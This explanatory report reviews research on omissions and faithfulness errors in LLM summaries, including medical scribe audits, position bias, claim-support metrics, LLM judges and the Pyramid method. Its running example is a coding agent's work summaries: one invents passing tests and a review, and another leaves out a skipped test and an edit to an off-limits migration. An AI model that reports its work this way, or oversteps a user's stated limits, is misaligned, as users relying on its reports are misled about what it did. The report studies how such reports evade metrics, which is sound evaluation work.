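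The researchers then had six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, summarize groups of documents or sections of a single document. They matched each summary sentence to the document that best supported it and averaged the scores by that document's position. In four of the six collections, most models' summaries were more faithful to the first and last documents than to those in between, which gave a U-shaped curve. In a fifth, the scores formed a roughly straight line. In the sixth, where each input had 100 documents, GPT-4o and a Claude model did worse on the middle documents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on them.

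This curve shows how accurate a summary is when it discusses the middle of the source, not how much of the middle it leaves out, because Wan and colleagues removed the effect of coverage from their scores. Earlier work they cite by Huang and colleagues (2024) gives more direct evidence of omissions. It found that summaries tend to concentrate on the first and last sections.

To check that position was the cause, they reordered the documents so that the most important ones came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, and had GPT-4o summarize them again. They measured importance by similarity to a human-written summary. The table shows the faithfulness scores, out of 100.

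| Collection | Original order | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (scientific abstracts) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents per input) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

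Wan and colleagues conclude that models are less faithful when the important documents are in the middle, but the table supports this only for MultiNews and MultiXScience. For the two collections of papers, the middle was the best place, and the averages across all five datasets are practically the same, at 80.6 for the middle and 80.9 for the beginning. The researchers base their conclusion on how much the score changed from that of the original order. Placing the important documents in the middle changed it the most, by 4.3 points on average, but this figure counts improvements as well as declines. The test does show that order matters, sometimes a great deal. In SummHay, putting the important documents last instead of first raised the score by 21.9 points. The researchers' explanation is that models shift their attention towards the end when the input is very long. In line with this, faithfulness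 on the two collections of papers fell as they added documents, then rose again past a certain length.

Their attempts to fix the problem mostly failed. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the middle documents helped in two collections, but the model often did not follow the instruction properly. For the medical papers, telling it to focus on the *top* documents did more for the middle. Three more elaborate methods did worse than the plain prompt on every collection:

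- summarizing each document separately and merging the results
- summarizing the documents in every possible order and combining those summaries
- keeping a running summary and updating it with one document at a time.

With a running summary, the model tended either to keep content from the first document or to focus on the latest one. The merging result conflicts with the Llama 3.1 8B experiments, where merging was the best remedy for errors near the end of a summary. The two sets of experiments used different models and texts, so merging may help in some settings, but it isn't a dependable fix.

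### Whether newer models still neglect the middle

The bias probably comes from training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) found that models learn to favour the beginning of a long text when trained on tasks that require information from anywhere in it, and the end when trained on tasks that mostly require recent information. Training on a mixture of the two produced the U-shape. If so, the curve may differ between models. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites studies in which some models favour the beginning and others the end, and the balance changes as the input gets longer.

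In question answering, the effect has become small. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy with the one document that contained the answer at five different positions among 20 documents. For English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. With 500 questions at each position, gaps of that size could be partly chance. Gaps were larger in some other languages (6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic), and position made almost no difference for models that reason at length before they answer.

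This is encouraging, but requests for summaries usually don't specify what to look for, as questions do. A model might be able to find any fact in a document and still give more space to whatever it read first. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, found signs of this in news summaries. Ma used 40 sets of three articles about abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The second and third articles did not differ in how closely the overviews matched them, so the bias was towards the beginning only, rather than towards both the beginning and the end (a U-shape).

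The preference was slight, at 0.02 to 0.04 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1, and the order had no significant effect on factual consistency. Ma did not count missing facts. Still, a reader of such an overview would get a little more of one side of the debate only because of the order of the articles. The evidence that summaries neglect the middle comes mainly from older systems, while some recent evidence suggests that current models favour the beginning.

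### Omissions compared with commission errors

Several audits have counted both omission and faithfulness errors in the same summaries. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 summarize 80 Mozilla bug reports under three headings: the steps that reproduce the bug, what happens, and what should happen. Three of the researchers labelled the results and found that about 47.9% had missing information and 12.3% had fabricated content.

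The abstract gives these figures as shares of the summaries, but they are probably shares of the sections under each heading, because no whole number out of 80 comes to 47.9% and the main text refers to "summary segments". The set-up encouraged omissions. Summaries were limited to 180 tokens, or 90 in a stricter condition, and the prompt instructed the model to invent nothing and to write "Not specified" where the report did not state something explicitly. A roughly four-to-one ratio under those conditions is weak evidence of what the same model would do with more space.

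Most of the other audits concern AI scribes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the study by Fox and colleagues, cites three earlier audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. Two are the studies by Kernberg and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues. The third is *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), in which Biro, Handley and colleagues had medical residents read scripted consultations aloud to two products and then look for errors in the notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues instead asked 31 physicians to assess notes from their own visits with real patients.

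The table shows each error type as a share of all errors found. Some commission figures are sums of the published numbers or estimates based on them. The remaining errors are mostly misplaced text or partly correct facts.

| Audit | Notes | How people or models found the errors | Omissions | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 | Reviewers with a checklist of key facts | 86% | 14% |
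| Draper and colleagues | 56 | Reviewers with a transcript | 84% | 16% |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | 22 | Residents who had read out the script | 83% | 11% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | Reviewers with a checklist of key facts | 76% | about 10% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | 22 | Residents who had read out the script | 54% | 21% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | Physicians answering a short survey | 45% | 52% |
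| Fox and colleagues | 565 | AI models proposing errors and others trying to refute them | 23% | 63% |

The products differ, but the counting methods probably explain much of the spread. A checklist consists of facts that ought to be in the note, so every gap counts as an omission, while an invented fact may correspond to nothing on the list. This raises the omission share. The survey lowered it by asking only whether a note contained each type of error, so a note that left out five things counted once. Omissions were still the most common single type, in 18% of notes, compared with 11.5% for invented information and 9.3% for real information that the scribe had got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. Together, though, the last two outnumber the omissions by 74 to 64. The survey probably also missed some omissions altogether, because physicians typically filled it in about four hours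 after the visit. As Biro and colleagues point out, a doctor can spot a false statement by reading the note but has to remember the consultation to notice that something is missing.

### Why the largest census found fewer omissions

Fox and colleagues' census is the largest of these audits and had the smallest share of omissions. The researchers used three scribes to produce 565 notes from 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations. An AI model searched every note twelve times, mostly for one known type of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. Of these, 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third model broke ties. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3%), though some findings describe the same error. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the findings. One upheld 20 of 21, and the other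 upheld all 12.

A search for omissions sent 1,284 candidates to the refuting models, and 6.1% survived, compared with 24.6% of the candidates for fabricated content. Confirming that a drug in the note never came up in the conversation is easy, but deciding whether a note *should* have mentioned a patient's smoking takes judgement, and the models were told to reject anything they could defensibly reject. If omissions had survived as often as fabrications, they would have been the largest class, at roughly 44% of all findings.

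To find out what the models were rejecting, Fox and colleagues had one model reread 40 of the rejected omissions. It judged that 42.5% were not important enough and 22.5% did not belong in that kind of note. In another 25%, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Whether these last cases count as omissions depends entirely on the counting rule. A doctor who looks for an allergy under "allergies" and doesn't find it might well call it an omission, even if it is mentioned three paragraphs later.

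The totals depended heavily on how strict the instruction was. On a sample of 1,295 candidates, the stricter of the two models accepted 9.3% when told to refute them and 79.0% when told to judge them as an informal reviewer would before signing the note. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The mix of errors changed much less. Omissions made up 22% to 34% of the accepted findings under all four standards that the researchers compared, so leniency alone can't account for the 54% to 86% in the earlier audits. Only 31% of the candidates themselves were omissions, which suggests that people who read a note with a list of expected facts look for different things from a model that searches for known types of error.

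One comparison uses the same unit, the share of notes with at least one omission. Fox and colleagues found 15.4%, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found. This share is probably the most useful figure for a reader who wants to know how often a scribe's note lacks something important, though both methods tend to undercount omissions.

Counting errors also gives an omitted minor detail the same weight as an omitted allergy. In Draper and colleagues' study, four doctors rated the severity of the errors and considered only 5.3% of omissions serious, compared with 18.8% of invented facts and 17.6% of inaccurate ones. But omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the serious errors. In Anderson and colleagues' study, 9 of the 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death involved omissions. In one simulated case, two of the five scribes left out a pregnant patient's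 aspirin allergy.

### Tasks with few omissions

Omissions can become rare if the task specifies exactly what to include, which leaves the model much less to infer about what the reader needs. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro fill in a form about each patient's medicines from videos that pharmacists had recorded with smart glasses. The form had fields for details such as name, strength and dose. Across 2,160 entries, the model made 10 omissions and 36 commission errors.

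When the same model received only the audio, omissions rose to 358 and commission errors to 52. Most of the errors concerned a medicine's strength and form, which are printed on the packet but which people often do not read aloud. These gaps are not really failures of summarization, because the model's source did not contain the information. In an audit that compares a summary with what happened, instead of with the record of it, such gaps can look like summarization failures.

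Omissions should also become rarer when the output doesn't have to be shorter than the source. For *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 63 psychiatrists' notes in language patients could understand. The new versions were 39% longer on average. The researchers found no omissions, but in a sample of 20 notes, speculative additions made up 41% of the 134 errors. One psychiatrist had written that the patient's family doctor was going on holiday, and the model added that this might affect the patient's care.

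Whether omissions are reported depends partly on how errors are labelled. One psychiatrist had written "No suicidality", which covers thoughts, intentions and behaviour, but the new version said only that the patient expressed no suicidal thoughts. The researchers classed this as a misinterpretation. However, the new sentence follows from the original, and its error is that it leaves out intentions and behaviour.

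## Checking a summary's claims against a long source

Checking a summary by hand takes someone who knows the source, which is expensive when the source is long. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired people who had already read one of 26 recent works of fiction, and paid them $200 per book to check five model-written summaries of it. Each book took about 11 hours. Automatic checks cost far less, and many of them follow roughly the same steps:

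1. Split the summary into claims that make sense on their own.
2. Find the passages of the source that bear on each claim.
3. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
4. Report the share of claims with support.

The last step gives a *claim-support score*:

score = (claims that the source supports) ÷ (all claims in the summary)

Summary A of the refund log contains three claims. The log supports the edit to the refund module, but not the 43 passing tests or the payments team's review, so A scores 1/3. The log supports both of Summary B's claims, so B scores 2/2.

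Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used this formula in *FActScore* to grade chatbots' biographies of people against Wikipedia, and ChatGPT scored 58%. They split the text into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The score depends on how finely a checker splits the text. For example, "All 43 tests pass" contains two claims, that the suite has 43 tests and that they all pass. The log supports the first, so a checker that separated them would give Summary A 2/4 instead of 1/3.

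The formula also assumes that all claims matter equally and that nobody would dispute whether the source supports them. Neither assumption suits a log well. A user about to release the refund fix cares much more about the tests than about which module the agent edited. People can also reasonably disagree about whether the source supports a claim, as they might over the sentences that Ding and colleagues classed as out-dependent.

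### Ways of deciding whether a source supports a claim

Older metrics such as ROUGE count the words a summary shares with another text. They are poor at detecting errors, since "all 43 tests pass" and "not all 43 tests pass" share nearly every word. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 14 metrics with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries. Word-overlap metrics correlated weakly or even negatively with the ratings.

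Newer metrics try to compare meanings. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) describes several families of them. *Entailment* metrics, such as FactCC (2020) and SummaC (2022), use a classifier to predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In step 6 of the refund log, 42 tests passed and 1 was skipped, so the classifier should label the claim "all 43 tests pass" a contradiction. It should label the claim about the payments team's review as neither implied nor contradicted by that step.

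*Question-answering* metrics, such as QAGS (2020) and QuestEval (2021), turn the summary's claims into questions and compare the summary's answers with the source's. For example, the answer to "How many tests pass?" is 43 in Summary A and 42 in the log. *LongSumEval* (2026) applies this method to long documents.

BARTScore (2021) calculates how likely a language model is to write the summary, given the source. This seems a weak test of support, because unsupported sentences can be likely too.

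Atomic-claim checking mainly splits a text into individual claims, which any of these methods could then judge. In Min and colleagues' automated version, a search retrieves passages from Wikipedia and a language model judges each fact against them. Its estimates of the chatbots' overall scores came within 2% of the human ones, but its accuracy on individual facts may have been lower than 98%, since wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in an average.

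LLM judges, of which G-Eval (2023) was an early example, are now common. A judge can grade a whole summary at once or one claim at a time. Its instructions are in plain language, so a researcher can change the definition of an error without training a new model. Smaller models trained specifically for checking, such as MiniCheck (2024), are cheaper to run.

### What goes wrong when the source is long

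Most of the earlier metrics were designed for short texts and cannot process a long source at once. One solution is to truncate the source, but this can remove the evidence for a claim. A checker given only the first five steps of the refund log would find no support for Summary B's accurate claim that 42 tests passed, because that result comes in step 6.

Another solution is to split the source into chunks, score each summary sentence against every chunk and merge the scores. Wan and colleagues found that keeping the highest score worked better than using the average or the lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, balanced accuracy was 63.3% for the highest, 59.9% for the average and 57.8% for the lowest. This makes sense because a claim usually needs support from only one place in the source.

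In a log, however, the rule can lead a checker to reject a true claim or accept an outdated one. "Two of the tests that failed at first now pass" is true, but it depends on steps 1, 5 and 6 together, so a checker that reads them separately may reject it. Step 1 fully supports "Three tests fail", but that claim is out of date by the end of the log.

A checker can also search the source for passages that resemble the claim and read only those. Kim and colleagues tested this on 723 claims from summaries of seven books. Human readers had marked 69 of the claims as unfaithful. The table gives F1 scores for detecting these 69 claims. F1 combines the share of unfaithful claims that a checker flags with the share of its flagged claims that are unfaithful, and its maximum is 1.

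| Evidence given to the checker | Model | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.167 |
| Five passages from a keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.249 |
| Quotations chosen by the human readers | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.259 |
| The whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.386 |
| The whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.582 |

The keyword search did badly, but the readers' own quotations helped little more, so finding passages can't be the only difficulty. Refuting half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning. For claims about writing style or intent, one reader explained, "an accurate citation would be the whole book". The models tested date from early 2024, and current ones would presumably do better with the same evidence.

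*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) also found that judgement was the main problem. It traced a system's mistakes on claims that the available evidence could settle. Of 62 errors, 56 were wrong verdicts reached even though the system had all the evidence, and only two occurred because it had dropped some. The researchers used small collections already known to contain the evidence, so search was easier than it would be in a long log. In a log with fifty similar test runs, a search for "42 tests passed" could easily return the wrong run.

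Giving the checker the entire source avoids that problem but makes the relevant lines harder to use. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models were usually less accurate with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of context than with 2,000, even when the right evidence was present. Wan and colleagues also found that rearranging the documents in one news collection changed the balanced accuracy of their GPT-4o judge by up to 7.8 points, although the collection had only 90 summaries. They recommend judging each document separately to avoid this, but that makes claims that depend on several documents harder to verify.

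### Changing the wording but not the facts

A checker should give the same score to two summaries that make the same claims in different words. Mujahid and colleagues' study, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, tested this for six metrics. They used human-written summaries of science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. The sources averaged 6,131, 10,840 and 14,652 tokens respectively. GPT-4o then altered each summary in seven ways that were supposed to keep it accurate:

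- paraphrasing it
- simplifying its sentences
- replacing words with synonyms
- using a less varied vocabulary
- making it more concise
- adding logically equivalent negations, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive"
- inserting an unrelated sentence from the source.

To handle the long sources, they searched for the *K* source sentences closest in meaning to each summary sentence *s*. They extended each by *w* sentences on either side to form passages *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, and kept the highest score that the metric *M* gave:

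score(*s*) = max { *M*(*s*, *d*₁), …, *M*(*s*, *d*ₖ) }

Each sentence gets a graded score rather than the yes-or-no verdict used in the claim-support formula, and a summary's score is the average over its sentences. The table shows the average results for the court judgments under four of the seven changes.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | More concise | Negations | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
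| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

AlignScore fell from 0.52 to 0.38 when GPT-4o paraphrased the summaries. On this metric, one summarizer might outscore another only because it copied more of the court's phrasing. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to a summary raised scores on every metric except MiniCheck, presumably because a copied sentence is easy to match to the source.

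UniEval and MiniCheck were much steadier, except on the negated summaries, where their scores roughly halved. That drop may be partly correct, although Mujahid and colleagues conclude that these metrics fail to handle logically equivalent negation. Their automatic check found that 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries contradicted the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for the other changes. They argue that a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in their own example, a statement that certain models learn from observations, usually in large datasets, became a statement that they do *not* learn from observations, usually in small ones, so a lower score for that sentence would be correct. Without the negations, the average score moved by at most 0.07 for MiniCheck and 0.04 for UniEval in each of the three collections,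 though individual summaries could vary more.

The differences between metrics are a bigger problem for interpreting a single score. The same human-written summaries of court judgments averaged 0.33 on one metric and 0.84 on another. MiniCheck alone averaged 0.84 for the judgments and 0.32 for the computer science papers. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which scores were most accurate, but a score of 0.5 clearly doesn't mean that half of a summary is wrong.

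Some of this variation comes from how much of the source the metric is given. For the court judgments, AlignScore averaged 0.36 when given only the retrieved sentences and 0.64 when also given two sentences on either side of each. MiniCheck rose from 0.47 to 0.60 with the same change. Its score in the table is higher, at 0.84, probably because it was given whole judgments, which fit in its 32,000-token window. If these summaries were mostly accurate, the short passages made many supported sentences look unsupported.

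In the legal and fiction collections, most metrics also gave lower scores to broad statements, those similar in meaning to many source sentences. In the computer science collection, broad statements often scored higher. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that several papers there may repeat the same point, so more passages would support a broad statement.

### How well LLM judges agree with people

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with human annotators' verdicts. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026), two annotators rechecked 741 of a judge's decisions about meeting summaries. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.84. The judge, the open model Qwen2.5 72B, agreed with them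 at only 0.57 to 0.63 on faithfulness and conciseness.

The judge's errors were also one-sided. When both annotators agreed with each other and the judge disagreed with them, the judge was too lenient in 87% to 94% of cases. Sood and colleagues therefore advise reading its scores as upper bounds. For example, suppose a source supports 80% of a summary's claims, and a judge accepts 98% of these and 40% of the unsupported ones. The reported score would be 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.4, or about 86%, and checking more summaries would not correct the inflation.

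Newer judges can do better. In *DocScope* (2026), a test of long-document understanding, the judges' agreement with humans on factual consistency, measured by kappa, was 0.77 for GPT-5.4, 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus. However, the task was not summarization, and the human annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.61 on a similar measure.

The most direct evidence on length comes from *LongNovel* (2026), which tested whether models could detect hallucinations in summaries of Chinese and English fiction. The table gives their balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

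| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |

The researchers conclude that accuracy tends to fall as texts get longer, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not get worse. The two longest lengths had only 100 summaries each, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. MiniCheck's much larger drop is less likely to be chance, and it shows that a checker that does well on shorter texts may not do well on longer ones. Models planted many of the errors by rewriting human summaries, so these rates may not apply to the errors that summarizers make on their own.

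Searching for passages did not reliably help here either. At 64,000 tokens, it lowered balanced accuracy from 68% to 51% for the older DeepSeek-V3 and raised it from 81% to 83% for GPT-5.2. The method cut each summary into short segments and accepted the summary only if every segment passed, so small error rates add up quickly. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of accurate segments would pass an accurate 20-segment summary only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), if its errors are independent.

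The judges in *LongNovel* often rejected accurate summaries over changes in wording or a missing minor detail, whereas Sood and colleagues' judge was too lenient. A correction factor from one study would therefore be unsafe to use in another. Judges designed for a specific kind of text may be more reliable, and *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reports good results for one that checks agents' work reports.

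Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Zhang and colleagues found that people often label a summary faithful when it is only mostly faithful, and they point out that a metric can rank first by making the same mistake. To estimate how often their own LLM judges erred, they had an annotator label 492 individual sentences. The best judge, Qwen3 32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst disagreed on up to 29%.

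### Deleting a true claim

Even a perfect judge would give Summary B full marks, because the claim-support score starts from the claims that a summary makes. Consider a more candid version:

> Summary C: The agent edited the refund module, and 42 tests passed. It skipped one failing test. The staging check timed out. The agent also edited a migration and restored it.

C makes five claims, counting the edit and restoration of the migration as one. The log supports all five, so C scores 5/5. Deleting the last three claims from C leaves B, whose score of 2/2 is also perfect, even though the user has lost everything that might have delayed the release.

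In general, if a summary makes *n* claims and the source supports *s* of them, deleting a supported claim lowers the score by

*s*/*n* − (*s* − 1)/(*n* − 1) = (*n* − *s*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

The numerator, *n* − *s*, is the number of unsupported claims, so deleting a true claim lowers the score if the summary also contains unsupported ones and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Summary A contains two unsupported claims, so deleting its one accurate sentence would lower its score from 1/3 to 0/2.

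An imperfect judge can even put a candid summary at a disadvantage. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and a developer keeps only summaries with a perfect score. B would pass about 90% of the time (0.95²) and C about 77% (0.95⁵). The gap could be wider in practice, because the claim about the migration depends on two separate steps of the log and the judge may be more likely to reject it wrongly.

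Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision, not recall, so a text with fewer facts may score higher. To detect what B leaves out, a checker would have to start from the log, work out which facts the user needed, and look for them in the summary.

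## Measuring omissions requires deciding what mattered

An omission rate depends heavily on which facts someone thinks the summary should have included. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 compare the records of 16 hospital stays, 1,808 sentences in all, with summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5 judged 574 of the sentences important and found 279 of those missing from the summaries. The omission rate is therefore 49% of the important sentences or 15% of all sentences, and a different view of what was important would change both figures.

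A list can also give some facts more weight than others. If it contains *n* facts, let *w*ᵢ be the weight of fact *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the summary conveys that fact and 0 if it doesn't. Then

coverage = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

and the omission rate is 1 − coverage. Here is one possible list for the refund log, applied to Summary B ("The agent edited the refund module, and 42 tests passed").

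| Fact | Weight | In Summary B? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the refund module | 2 | Yes |
| 42 tests passed | 2 | Yes |
| The agent skipped a failing test | 3 | No |
| The agent edited a migration and restored it | 3 | No |
| The staging check timed out | 2 | No |

B scores 4/12, or 0.33, and the more candid Summary C scores 12/12, although both had perfect claim-support scores. But someone who considered the skipped test and the migration minor might give each a weight of 1, which would raise B's score to 4/8, or 0.50. Without weights, B scores 2/5, or 0.40. We can't tell from the log alone which of these scores is right.

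### The Pyramid method

One way to choose the weights is to see what people include when they summarize the same text. In 2003, the Document Understanding Conference, which evaluated summarization systems, compared each summary with a single reference summary written by a person. Judges estimated what percentage of each point in the reference the other summary expressed. The scores were erratic, with some human summaries scoring as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries as high as 0.5.

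In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau proposed an alternative called the Pyramid method. Several people summarize the same material independently. Annotators divide the summaries into *content units*, pieces of meaning no longer than a clause, and match units that mean the same thing in different words. A unit's weight is the number of people who included it. In one example, four people summarized articles about the Lockerbie bombing. All four mentioned that two Libyans had been accused of it, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three people dated the indictment to 1991, so the date has a weight of 3.

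The pyramid method is named for the distribution of its weights, with a few units that everyone includes at the top and many that only one person includes at the bottom. Four 100-word summaries together contained about 34 to 40 different units, and ten contained about 60, so additional writers kept including facts that no one else had thought worth including.

The weights in the refund example could have come from three people. All three would have mentioned the skipped test and the migration, and two would have mentioned each of the other facts. That makes 12 mentions, an average of four facts per person.

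Unlike the coverage formula, Nenkova and Passonneau's score allows for length. It divides the total weight of a summary's units by the highest total possible for the same number of units. B has two units with a total weight of 4, and the two heaviest units on the list have a total weight of 6, so B scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the skipped test and the migration had the lower weights, B would score 4/4. The score therefore measures how well a summary uses its space, and a summary can get a perfect score while leaving out most of the list.

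Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, compare this to precision and add a modified score that is closer to recall. The modified score divides a summary's weight by the highest weight possible for a summary of average length among those written by humans. If that average is four facts, the highest possible weight is 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, and B scores 4/10. At the 2005 conference, the modified score distinguished better between systems and agreed more closely with other human ratings. The coverage formula is even stricter, because a summary must include everything on the list to get full marks.

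### How many people it takes

A list of what mattered is unreliable if it is based on one person's summary. Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten summaries for each of three sets of news articles and scored individual summaries against lists built from the others. When the list came from one person's summary, the score of the summary being tested could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on which person's was used. The table shows how larger groups compared with a group of nine.

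| People behind the list | Chance of a different verdict on two summaries | Correlation with the ranking from nine people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.00 |

The recommendation to use four or five people is based on only three sets of articles and may not hold for other kinds of text. One summary about a crisis at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against a list of facts from three people and 0.52 against a list from nine. The summary left out several facts, such as the president's role in ending the shutdown, that had little weight in the first list but a lot in the second.

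Even with a fixed list, people disagree about which facts a summary contains. In 2005, pairs of annotators checked the same summaries against lists of 88 to 171 units. Their agreement averaged between 0.49 and 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paired annotators' modified scores still correlated at 0.78 to 0.95, partly because different errors can add up to the same total.

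The method has two weaknesses that matter more for an agent log than for news. First, it judges a fact's importance by how many people include it in their summaries. If three programmers summarized the refund log without knowing that the user had put migrations off limits, all three might leave out the migration edit, and it would get no weight. The user's instruction is better evidence of what the user needs than the choices of three strangers. Second, the method scores each unit separately, as Nenkova and Passonneau acknowledge, and so does the coverage formula. B earns 2 points for "42 tests passed" even though the sentence is misleading without a mention of the skipped test.

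### Later lists of key facts

Building a pyramid takes a lot of work. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes a 2019 revision that reduces the work by no longer merging or weighting the units, and several attempts to automate the process. Researchers were slow to adopt these methods. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) reported that most researchers still relied on variants of the word-overlap metric ROUGE.

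Language models made it easier to automate the measurement of omissions. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of *key facts*, short sentences that each contain one important piece of information, and has a model decide which of them a summary conveys. Its completeness score is the share of key facts conveyed, with each fact counted equally, so summary B would score 2/5.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 summaries of news articles. The completeness scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human scores when people wrote the key facts, and 0.57 when GPT-4 extracted them. G-Eval, which has a model grade the summary as a whole, had a correlation of 0.31. However, the human scores were based on the same human-written key facts, which gave that list an advantage. The lower correlation for GPT-4's list shows that it was different, but not that it was worse. They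 nevertheless argue that people should write the list where possible, because people understand the priorities of a field such as medicine or sales. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) uses the same measure and also uses a model's key facts only when it has none from people.

People also disagree about how much information counts as one "fact". One common definition is a unit of information that needs no further splitting, but *QAPyramid* (2024) criticizes this definition as ambiguous. In the refund example, "the agent edited a migration and restored it" could just as well be two facts. B's unweighted score would then fall from 2/5 to 2/6, and if both facts had a weight of 3, its weighted score would fall from 4/12 to 4/15.

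### Building an answer key for medical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* ran into most of these problems when it built a set of medical notes with known omissions. It used the notes to test whether LLM judges would notice the gaps (mostly they didn't), so it had to make sure that each omitted fact was important and really missing.

Two public collections of simulated consultations include the clinicians' own notes, which were the obvious answer key. The researchers had a model audit 98 of these notes against the transcripts, and it found differences that could affect a patient's care in every one, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts made up just over half of all differences, including minor ones. Other notes turned a tentative remark into a firm statement, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

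The audit does not establish that all 98 notes were poor, because it relied on one model with a strict standard, and the notes in one collection are brief by design. But anyone who treats such notes as complete will count a scribe's correct additions as errors and overlook anything that both the scribe and the clinician left out.

The researchers therefore built their lists from the transcripts. A model extracted the facts that a complete note should contain and backed each with a short quotation. Further model calls checked that the transcript supported every fact, that the facts mattered clinically, and that nothing came from outside the transcript. In one collection of real recordings, the initial instructions produced unusable lists for 19 of 57 consultations, partly because the model presented garbled speech as fact. Corrections reduced this to 4.

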